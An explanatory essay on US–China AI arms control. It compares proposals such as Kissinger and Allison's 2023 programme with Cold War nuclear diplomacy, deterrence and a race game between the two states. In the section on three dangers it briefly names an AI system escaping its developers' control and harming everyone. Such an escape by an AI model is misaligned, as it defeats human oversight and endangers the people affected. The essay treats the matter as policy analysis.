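# US–China AI arms control and the model of Cold War nuclear diplomacy

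## What the Cold War rivals learned to agree on

Arms control means limits or rules on weapons, tacit or written, that rivals accept because each is safer with them. Most of what governments know about it comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear arsenals against each other for four decades and negotiated over them for much of that time. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (October 2023), Henry A. Kissinger and Graham Allison urged Washington and Beijing to draw on that experience in dealing with artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with a private conversation between the two presidents. Kissinger had negotiated with Moscow in the 1970s as Richard Nixon's national security adviser and secretary of state, and Allison is a Harvard political scientist.

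Cold War nuclear diplomacy has an uneven record. The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was by far the most ambitious, and it failed completely. The agreements Washington and Moscow later reached covered much less, and the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons lapsed in February 2026.

### The plan of 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy for international control. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist. According to the Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*, the board took its central idea from Oppenheimer, who proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run the facilities,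 materials and processes that a country could use to make a bomb. Inspection mattered less under this scheme because no country would have a dangerous programme to inspect. The Acheson–Lilienthal report left out enforcement because its writers did not want to suggest that they mistrusted Moscow.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority and added penalties. He explained why in his speech of 14 June (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). If only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions. But a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment therefore had to be fast, and no permanent member of the Security Council could be allowed to veto it.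 The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls and penalties were in force.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the same steps in the opposite order. Under his draft convention, states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and legislate penalties within six, according to a newspaper report of the time (*Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, National Library of New Zealand). Controls would come afterwards. In February 1947 he argued at length that the American plan was one-sided and served a monopoly that could not last (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He agreed that violators should be punished, but he rejected a system that dropped the veto and so assumed that the great powers were the likely cheats.

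By then the plan had little chance of taking effect. The UN's atomic commission had adopted a report containing it on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). But Moscow could block it in the Security Council.

Better terms would probably not have produced an agreement, although each side was asking the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to let outsiders run its atomic industry while America still had bombs, and Gromyko wanted America to destroy its bombs with no means of checking what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. He did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, according to cables from his own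 papers examined in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But this came after Americans criticised the Soviet position for ignoring control, and after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center interprets the approval as an effort to deny Washington any political advantage from its nuclear monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

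American officials were not bargaining either. They saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe at a time when their own army was demobilizing, and according to the Department of Energy's history, they never considered concessions on the core of the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

### Deterrence and the second strike

With international control out of reach, each government looked for safety in its own weapons. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harm greater than anything it could gain. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, thought many people in the 1950s were badly wrong to believe that deterrence came automatically once both sides had the bomb.

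Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, disputed a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if each bomber had its own base and a shelter that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, he replied, its chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million. Deterrence therefore depends far less on how many weapons a country owns than on how many it could still use after the enemy's best attack. Retaliation with those surviving weapons is called a second strike. It also requires that someone survive to give the order, that the order get through, and that the bombers or missiles reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy targets that may have shelters of their own. The whole force must also be affordable and safe to run in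 peacetime, year after year.

By the late 1960s the United States had more than enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, counted 1,000 missile launchers in protected underground sites, 656 more on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any moment, and about 600 long-range bombers. The alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. McNamara called this ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a surprise attack "assured destruction". He distinguished firing first, which any nuclear power can do, from a first-strike capability, which is the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. He held that neither country had that capability or could expect to get it.

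Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), either side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The Soviet Union was working toward this ability. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara interpreted the new Soviet missile silos, which were hardened and spread out, as a sign that Moscow was worried about an American first strike and wanted a retaliatory force that could survive one.

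The United States was safer if Soviet missiles could survive an attack. A leader who believes an attack would destroy his missiles on the ground has a reason, in a crisis, to fire them while he still can. His opponent can work this out and has a reason to fire even earlier, so a war could start even if neither side wants one. If both forces can survive an attack, this pressure goes away because neither side loses much by waiting. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for how far a situation removes the advantage of striking first. It gives each side an interest in the safety of the other's weapons, which is not how military planners normally think.

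Kissinger and Allison write that both governments tried to escape mutual assured destruction (MAD) and accepted it when they found they could not. The United States began to learn this early, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy confronted Moscow over missiles it had placed on the island. US intelligence estimated at the time that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

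### What they agreed, and in what order

The first agreements were those that required the smallest concessions. Even while both governments were seeking superiority, they reached an informal understanding that neither would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory, since a rival who could see what the other was doing was less likely to make a mistake. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, they set up a hotline between the capitals. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which had been spreading radioactive fallout over their own citizens. They continued testing underground and developing new weapons.

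The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because each new nuclear state could threaten them both. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in the UN system, check that their civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs. Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries under that pledge and only nine with nuclear weapons, and they call the treaty perhaps the most consequential result of the whole arms control effort. Neither the test ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed any warheads from the American or Soviet arsenals.

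The rivals took longer to agree on limits to their own forces, and the hardest idea to get across was that a defence against missiles could threaten the other side. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops nine in ten. If its enemy launches a full surprise attack, 100 warheads still get through, enough to ruin the country. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 of its enemy's warheads, the enemy can fire back only 100, and ten get through. The shield therefore protects its owner best when the owner strikes first, and both sides know this. The undefended country has good reason to build more warheads and, in a crisis, to use them early.

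McNamara made this kind of case in person to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. A National Security Archive (2021) photo caption describes Kosygin as "bemused". McNamara made the case publicly in September, in a speech summarised in the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*. He said that if the United States built a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, the Soviets would enlarge their offensive forces enough to cancel it out, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon". In the same speech he announced an American ABM deployment, so his argument had not fully prevailed at home either. His own military chiefs were pressing for a large system and cited intelligence on a Soviet one, known as Tallinn, as proof of hostile intent. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, later intelligence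 showed that Tallinn was weak and posed no real threat to American retaliation.

In 1972, five years after Glassboro, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences on both sides. They signed it together with the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which restrained the growth in missile launchers. A country is unlikely to stop adding missiles while its rival is building defences against them, so it made sense to limit both together. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed the same year, gave the two navies rules for avoiding collisions and provocations. A second SALT treaty followed in 1979.

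At a summit in Geneva on 21 November 1985, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used similar words in 1982, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. The first half of the declaration amounts to saying that neither side has a first-strike capability or expects one, and the second half follows from that. This was a real admission from two governments whose officers still planned for nuclear war, but it bound neither to remove a missile. Eleven months later, at Reykjavik, the two men discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and whether its testing should stay in the laboratory. Gorbachev was now raising the objection to missile defence that McNamara had raised earlier.

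Still, treaties followed. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles, stationed in or near Europe, gave the other side very little time to decide whether a warning was real, so both sides gained from their removal. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range forces rather than just slowing their growth, and inspectors checked the cuts. The two presidents made further cuts that year without a treaty. It is hard to say how much of this to credit to the Geneva sentence. Mint reports the common view that it helped create the conditions, but Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race surely counted for more.

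Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech and the test ban, and nine more before the superpowers limited their own arsenals. By then they had been through the Cuban missile crisis, and American superiority had given way to rough parity. Kissinger later wrote that strategies formed in the period of superiority "had to be reexamined" when Nixon took office in 1969. One pair of rivals cannot prove that parity and a crisis like Cuba are necessary, but the record suggests that states will agree early on measures that require little sacrifice, and will limit the weapons they most rely on only after they have given up hope of winning with them.

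### After New START

Much of this structure is now gone. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. That left New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010 and which took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). It expired on 5 February 2026. Bunn points out in *Last nuclear weapons limits expired* that the two largest nuclear forces are now under no binding restraint for the first time in more than half a century.

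In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed a stopgap in which both countries would keep to New START's central limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Donald Trump called it a good idea but never formally answered. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister later said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials, Liang adds, asked for a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START had left out, and deal with China's growing stockpile. Liang also reports that China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" because the two larger powers had to cut first.

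China's much smaller arsenal partly explains that refusal. According to Mint, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that at the start of 2026 the United States had 5,042 warheads, Russia had 5,420 and China had only 620. Beijing is expanding its arsenal quickly, and no treaty caps it. From the Chinese side, a limit now would lock in an eightfold disadvantage, and Moscow and Washington did not cap their own forces until they were roughly level. American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear matters in November 2023 but did not continue them.

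Later in 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen alongside an Asia-Pacific summit and repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence in a joint declaration. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* reports that the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit the three countries to a treaty.

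## What Kissinger and Allison proposed in 2023

### How Kissinger came to the idea

Kissinger spent several years explaining why arms control would be hard to apply to AI before he proposed applying it. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded him to attend a lecture on AI at the 2016 Bilderberg conference, according to TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*. The lecture was about AlphaGo, the first computer program to beat a professional at Go. Kissinger was bewildered that a program could develop a new style of play by playing against itself.

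In February 2019 the columnist Thomas Friedman asked Kissinger, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whether his experience with nuclear weapons made him want similar rules for AI. Kissinger replied that arms control had been a "theory of numbers", concerned with reducing how many weapons each country had. It had depended on each side seeing what the other owned, which would be very hard to arrange for AI. For that reason, he said, "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). A government whose missiles can survive an attack wants its enemy to know about them, because they cannot deter anyone who is unaware of them. If secrecy is an advantage in AI, even a government with peaceful intentions loses something by opening its laboratories. Kissinger told another audience that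 AI was "much more complicated than nuclear arms control", according to APSIA's *Johnson Center conference addresses cyberwarfare and artificial intelligence*. He said the United States had good estimates of Russian forces in the Cold War, whereas some countries do not even admit to using cyber weapons.

By November 2022 Kissinger, then 99, was calling for talks anyway. He told a forum at Washington National Cathedral that without limits on AI, the leading powers were in "a mad race for some catastrophe". Ignatius's *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* records the speech he imagined Joe Biden making to Xi Jinping. Biden would say that their decisions on AI-driven warfare could destroy the world and that neither could gain an advantage from such warfare, so they should begin by agreeing not to fight a high-tech war against each other. Each country might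 then set up a small institution to inform its leader of the dangers, and the two institutions might keep in touch. When someone asked whether he was optimistic, Kissinger said that AI would destroy humanity if nobody solved the problem, and "we have no choice". This argument from necessity does not answer the objection he had raised at MIT.

Allison (2023) recalls in *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life* that when Kissinger first brought up AI, Allison replied that it was "a bridge too far" for two men without technical training. Schmidt became a tutor to both. For two years, Kissinger and Allison chaired a small seminar on whether and how anyone could constrain the most catastrophic uses of AI. Allison names Schmidt, Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman, Craig Mundie and James Manyika as members, who between them had helped to run Google, DeepMind, LinkedIn and Microsoft.

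In July 2023, aged 100, Kissinger flew to Beijing. He discussed Taiwan, Ukraine and AI with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to Caixin Global (2023), and met Xi the next day. On 11 October he told the visiting Chinese scholar Wang Jisi in New York that he and Allison would soon publish advice for the Biden–Xi summit planned for November in San Francisco. He also offered to coordinate the American side of unofficial talks on AI, Wang Jisi writes in a memoir on Peking University's website. *Foreign Affairs* published the article on 13 October, and Kissinger died on 29 November.

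### Shared interests and a narrow window

Kissinger and Allison begin with the Cold War rivals, who raced to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people but still discovered "islands of shared interests". Several concerned third parties. Neither government wanted other states to get the bomb. Each also had reason to fear a rogue officer or a terrorist getting hold of the other's weapons, so it made sense for them to discuss how they secured their arsenals. The United States had developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, that stopped anyone from using a weapon without the right codes, and Soviet weapons would be safer with something similar.

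Allison restated the point as a ranking of preferences in *The National Insecurity of AI*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials and other national security experts. He wrote that each superpower would have most liked to be the only country with the bomb. Its second choice was to share it with one rival, and its third was to share it with several. Once the first choice was gone, both governments wanted to keep other countries from getting it.

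The argument carries over to AI only if AI has two leaders as well. Kissinger and Allison say it does, because in 2023 only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models. They saw this as a narrow window that would close as the technology spread and as each country built AI into its defences. They wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which they said some experts expected within five years, or by about 2028. Views of the two countries' relative positions changed quickly. At an event with Allison after the article appeared, Schmidt put China "a couple of years" behind, according to Russia Matters. In November 2024, with Allison moderating, he said that the United States was falling behind China, as The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported.

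### The proposals they rejected

Others proposed more drastic measures that year. Elon Musk wanted developers to pause for six months, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a global governmental body to control it. Kissinger and Allison dismiss all three ideas. They argue that similar proposals failed in the nuclear era because they would have required the leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that these would too.

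The sovereignty objection is strongest against the world body, since Baruch's Atomic Development Authority failed partly on those grounds, but it is weak against the pause. Every arms control treaty restricts what a government may do. In 1963 both superpowers signed, as sovereign states, a test ban that required them to stop something they were already doing. A six-month pause might be unwise or impossible to verify, but it would not take away more sovereignty than the test ban did. Kissinger and Allison could have objected that neither country would know whether the other had stopped, but that objection would apply equally to most of the limits they might want themselves.

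They support the dismissal by claiming that no great power has ever given up developing a new technology while it feared that a competitor might use that technology to threaten its survival. As evidence, they cite Britain and France, which built their own nuclear weapons even though they were American allies.

Even if every case in history supports this claim, it proves less than Kissinger and Allison need, because it concerns only giving up a technology altogether. A state can develop a technology and still accept limits on how much of it to build, how to test it or what to use it for, and most of the treaties they praise earlier in the article set limits of that kind. The claim therefore counts against Yudkowsky's call for abolition but hardly against Musk's call for a pause, which would only delay development.

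The claim also depends on each country's fear of its competitor. An agreement could reduce that fear if each country could confirm that the other had stopped, and the historical pattern would then no longer apply. British and French behaviour shows that allies did not want to rely entirely on American weapons, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done if the Soviet Union had verifiably renounced the bomb. The rule is also hard to test, because there have been few great powers and few technologies that threatened their survival, and a defender can always reject a counterexample by saying that the country was not a great power or was not really afraid.

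Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from a similar premise, that states want AI, but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, they put the chance that a treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as it can. Their conclusion also rests on the claim that China would sign an agreement and break it while American law held American companies to its terms, and they cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They also argue that inspectors cannot count and cap a general-purpose technology as they can missiles. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote that part of the paper.

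Kissinger and Allison had already conceded much of the point about counting, so the sharper disagreement is over Chinese motives. Dodge and Hochberg say that Beijing would join a regime only to the extent that its leaders expected a comparative advantage from it. Self-interest alone does not prevent arms control, since Washington and Moscow were also self-interested. It becomes an obstacle if anything that helps China must hurt the United States. That may be true of a general slowdown, which would help whichever country was behind, but it is much less plausible for a measure that keeps terrorists from using AI to make a virus.

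### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

Kissinger and Allison consider the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and they discuss three differences.

Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, but private companies are building AI. Kissinger and Allison describe these companies as far ahead of any government effort and locked in a "gladiatorial struggle" with one another. They argue that companies weighing risks and rewards for themselves are certain to give too little weight to the national interest. An American president could promise Moscow fewer missiles because his government owned them, but he would need some legal power over a private company before he could promise Beijing anything about that company's models. The article's proposals therefore begin with domestic measures.

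AI is also digital, whereas a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, and can be counted once it is built. Kissinger and Allison note that the Cold War rivals accepted constraints where each could verify what the other was doing. They think AI advances mainly in people's minds and in laboratories, and that its deployment is hard to observe. Kissinger raised the same objection at MIT, and they don't answer it in the article. The objection may be overstated, because training the largest models takes large numbers of chips, which are physical objects.

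The last difference is speed. Nuclear arms control took decades, and Kissinger and Allison believe AI is moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. They conclude that the two countries must start talking at once, before either has finished working out its own policy. It is less clear how this fits with the last part of their programme, formal negotiations and a new international agency. That part draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was signed 23 years after Hiroshima.

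### The programme, step by step

Kissinger and Allison's first proposal is that every company with enough computing power to train new models, and every company or research group developing them, should set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work. They were fairly hopeful about this because leaders of seven AI companies had gone to the White House in July 2023 to pledge guidelines for safety, security and trust. They credit the major developers with recognising duties to the country and to humanity as well as to their shareholders, which is generous given that they had compared the developers to gladiators a few paragraphs earlier.

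Because study groups cannot compel anyone, Kissinger and Allison proposed a national commission as the next step. The president and Congress would appoint respected former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, without regard to party. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards. These should include continuous assessment of the computing power needed to train models such as GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model in 2023, and a requirement that companies stress-test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. Kissinger and Allison modeled the commission on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired and which reported in 2021.

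Washington should not wait for all this before talking to Beijing. Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to hold a private, face-to-face conversation around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each president would answer three questions:

- How does he personally assess the risks of AI?
- What is his country doing to prevent uses of AI that pose catastrophic risks?
- How is it making sure that its companies do not export such risks?

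The questions suit a first meeting because they ask each leader about his own thinking and his own country's conduct, so neither has to accuse the other or concede anything. A president whose government has done little would find the second and third awkward to answer, which might push him to do more before the next meeting. At Davos in January 2026, Allison again called for "continuous, candid, private conversations" between the two governments, according to Xu (2026), in *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, although he was speaking about trade and Taiwan.

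To prepare for later rounds, the presidents would create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about the consequences. Kissinger and Allison model it on Track II dialogue, in which experts from two countries talk without formally representing their governments. Participants can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, but they cannot make a deal. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, a later essay that favours unofficial talks, argues that they cannot replace direct contact between governments.

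Other governments with advanced AI programmes would join only after that, in formal negotiations on an international framework, while their scientists and members of their national commissions kept up a separate dialogue. The framework would include an agency comparable to the IAEA. Kissinger and Allison put this agency last, where Baruch had wanted the international authority at the beginning, and their sequence is closer to the order in which the Cold War agreements came. But American and Soviet leaders set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, while Kissinger and Allison ask the American and Chinese presidents to act before anything comparable has happened.

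### What the article leaves out

Although its title refers to arms control, the article does not propose any limit or rule that both the United States and China should accept, such as giving up a capability, capping computing power, or banning a use of AI. Its two mandatory safeguards would apply to American companies, and it does not call for matching rules in China. Kissinger's 2022 suggestion, a promise not to fight a high-tech war, was vague and probably unenforceable, but it was at least a commitment. The article also does not propose that humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the one principle the two presidents endorsed a year later. That agreement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

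Kissinger and Allison also do not explain how compliance would be checked. They want an agency like the IAEA, but its inspectors track nuclear material, which they can weigh and measure, and Kissinger and Allison acknowledge that AI offers nothing so tangible. They do not say what the new inspectors would inspect, or whether they would visit American and Chinese laboratories or only those of everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the superpowers keep their arsenals. An agency built on that pattern would respect the sovereignty of the United States and China but do little about the most advanced models, which those two countries develop.

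Kissinger and Allison proposed no penalty for a government that breaks its commitments. They may have avoided the subject because Baruch had centred his plan on swift punishment, and the loss of the veto was one of Gromyko's main objections. Their article mentions that China lags in making the most advanced AI chips, but not the American export controls that had been cutting China off from them since October 2022. The controls were a central grievance for Beijing. When officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to them, according to people who attended and spoke to the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

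Some of this vagueness is defensible. Kissinger and Allison say that any choices made now will need repeated revision as people learn more, and a public list of limits could have given both governments something to reject before their presidents had spoken. But the vagueness also makes success hard to recognise. When Biden and Xi met in San Francisco and agreed to set up government talks on AI, Kissinger felt "some satisfaction", according to Allison. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, called the same agreement "nebulous". Both reactions are reasonable, because Kissinger and Allison had asked only for the kind of conversation that the presidents had.

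### Allison's second thoughts

Allison's Aspen paper still defends the proposal. He argues, against strategists who call talks with China pointless, that the Soviet Union was as deadly an adversary as the world has seen, and that it and the United States found common ground before either understood how nuclear technology would develop.

He is more doubtful than the article about nearly everything else. He has concluded that nobody knows how likely the extreme risks are or what to do about them. In the article, the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities, and he now calls them "more salient". He reports that nearly all American national security experts believe their country must stay ahead in AI, and he assumes that Xi has the same ambition for China. He again quotes the sentence about great powers never forgoing a threatening technology.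 In the article, that sentence was a reason to prefer modest proposals to drastic ones. In the Aspen paper, it helps to explain why both countries are competing for supremacy, but it doesn't indicate where that competition should stop.

Allison's greatest doubt is about the US government. Some of the people most alarmed by AI had suggested that it nationalise the leading companies, which Allison calls "sheer fantasy". He argues that Americans trust their government far less than they did after the Second World War, and that politicians who are always raising money have to consider the interests of wealthy donors and companies. Unless there is a major catastrophe, he expects the government to be no more successful at limiting AI over the next decade than it was at limiting social media companies over the last one. The 2023 programme relied on mandatory safeguards at home. If Allison is right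 that the government will struggle to impose them, an American president will have little to say when Xi asks what the United States is doing to prevent catastrophic uses of AI.

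## Whether AI creates anything like nuclear deterrence

Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals after each concluded that it could not escape the other's retaliation. If AI put the United States and China in the same position, each would have a reason for restraint that did not depend on trusting the other, and the comparison with nuclear weapons would be much stronger. But two countries can face the same danger without deterring each other, because deterrence depends on several fairly demanding conditions.

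### What makes retaliation deter

Suppose a country has 1,000 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack destroys 90% of them. If the country fires the remaining 100 and 80% get through, 80 warheads explode on the attacker's territory and destroy most of its large cities, even though its surprise attack went extraordinarily well.

The damage a country can do in retaliation depends on the share of its warheads that survive a first strike and the share of those that reach their targets. Both superpowers worked hard to keep these shares high. Kissinger and Allison describe the nuclear triad of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles as a kind of insurance, since an enemy that found a weakness in one would still face the others.

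A surviving force deters only if the attacker can foresee the damage, the victim knows who attacked, and neither side expects a new technology to destroy nearly all the enemy's warheads or stop the ones that are left. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions for nuclear deterrence, including an unmistakable act that triggers retaliation and a shared understanding of how the arrangement works. They find that AI clearly fails four of the seven and may fail the other three.

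Nobody has good estimates of how likely the worst dangers of AI are or how much damage they would do. President Kennedy could only guess at the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, which Allison recalls he put at between one in three and even, but he knew what such a war would do. Eoin McNamara notes that some experts see little hard scientific evidence that AI threatens human existence, and a government that agrees with them will not hold back out of fear.

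Retaliation is also hard to define. A country that pulls ahead in AI has not attacked anyone, so its rival has nothing to retaliate against. By the time it uses its lead in an attack, the rival may no longer be able to respond. Wildeford and Delaney leave this condition open because nobody knows what attacks with advanced AI will look like or whether defences will hold. The retaliation the United States and China can count on today still comes from their nuclear weapons.

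A missile's launch site usually reveals who fired it. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI attacks to be much harder to trace, since an AI system could imitate another country's coding style and communications, and a swarm of autonomous programs might have no obvious operator. This matters mainly for covert attacks, because a missile strike on a data centre would be no harder to trace than before.

### Whether AI could expose nuclear forces

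AI might also change the nuclear balance. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman who tutored Kissinger and Allison, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper warns of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI that can find mobile missile launchers. A country that could find both would be close to the first-strike capability that Robert McNamara believed neither superpower could expect to get.

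Submarines at sea are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy, and an attacker must destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. If the enemy had ten on patrol and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, it would get all ten only about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance against each, it would succeed about 90% of the time, which still leaves roughly one chance in ten that a vessel carrying dozens of warheads survives. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a method that detected one submarine would probably detect others of the same type. That makes complete success more likely than in this calculation. But a single unnoticed flaw could also ruin the whole attack, and nobody could rehearse it properly.

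AI may pick out a submarine's faint signal, but only if a sensor recorded it. An attacker must therefore first spread sensors across a great deal of ocean and keep weapons close enough to use what they find. The other navy can also use AI to plan its patrols or run decoys. In a RAND report on AI and warfare, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding versus finding as one of four basic military contests that AI could reshape, and they call their assessment preliminary. Wildeford and Delaney think a country that trailed in AI could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike. Neither source shows that anyone can now track a submarine fleet well enough to attempt a first strike.

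AI could still do harm long before it made a disarming first strike possible. China has an estimated 620 warheads, and this calculation generously assumes that all of them are ready to fire. If an attack destroyed 90% and 80% of the rest arrived, about 50 would explode on American soil. If AI improved tracking enough to raise the share destroyed to 99%, the number would fall to about five. With the same improvement against the American stockpile of 5,042, about 40 would still arrive. Five explosions should be enough to deter any sane president, but Chinese planners would not want to depend on that, and they would have good reason to build more warheads. Washington might want better tracking only for leverage in a crisis, with no intention of striking, but Beijing could not be sure of that.

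### Three dangers with different logic

Advocates of cooperation often group three separate dangers together when they say that advanced AI threatens everyone, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about all three. One country might use AI to gain a decisive advantage over another. A terrorist group might use it to make a virus or attack power grids. An AI system might escape its developers' control and harm the country that built it along with everyone else.

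The United States and China do not usefully share the danger of a decisive AI advantage, because each hopes to gain the advantage it fears the other will get. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone controls superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A government that takes this comparison seriously has a reason to race faster.

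Terrorists could use an American or Chinese AI model to design a virus that kills people in both countries. Neither government can protect itself from this by threatening the other with retaliation, because the attacker would be a third party, possibly one with no territory to strike. Both governments have to keep the dangerous capability out of terrorists' hands.

Losing control of an AI system comes closer to mutual assured destruction (MAD), because a country that builds the system recklessly may destroy itself. In one way this penalty is more reliable than nuclear retaliation, since nobody has to decide to carry it out. But each government may believe its own engineers are careful enough to keep control, and a country that stays out of the race can also be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

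### A race that both sides can lose

A simple game shows how much this matters. Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If either races, there is a chance *q* of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. A country that races alone gains 10 from its lead, and its rival loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lead. If both restrain, each gains 3 from slower and safer progress. The numbers are illustrative. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the country making the choice.

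| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | −10 − 100*q* |
| **Race** | 10 − 100*q* | −100*q* |

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If its rival shows restraint, a country gets 8 from racing and 3 from restraint. If its rival races, it gets −2 from racing and −12 from restraint. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −2, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country will keep a promise of restraint unless it would be punished for breaking it.

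Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint once 10 − 100*q* falls below 3, which happens when *q* exceeds 0.07. When *q* is 10%, a country that breaks a mutual pause gets 0 instead of 3, so it has no reason to break it. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too, because −10 is better than −20. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each will settle for a hare if he doubts the others will cooperate.

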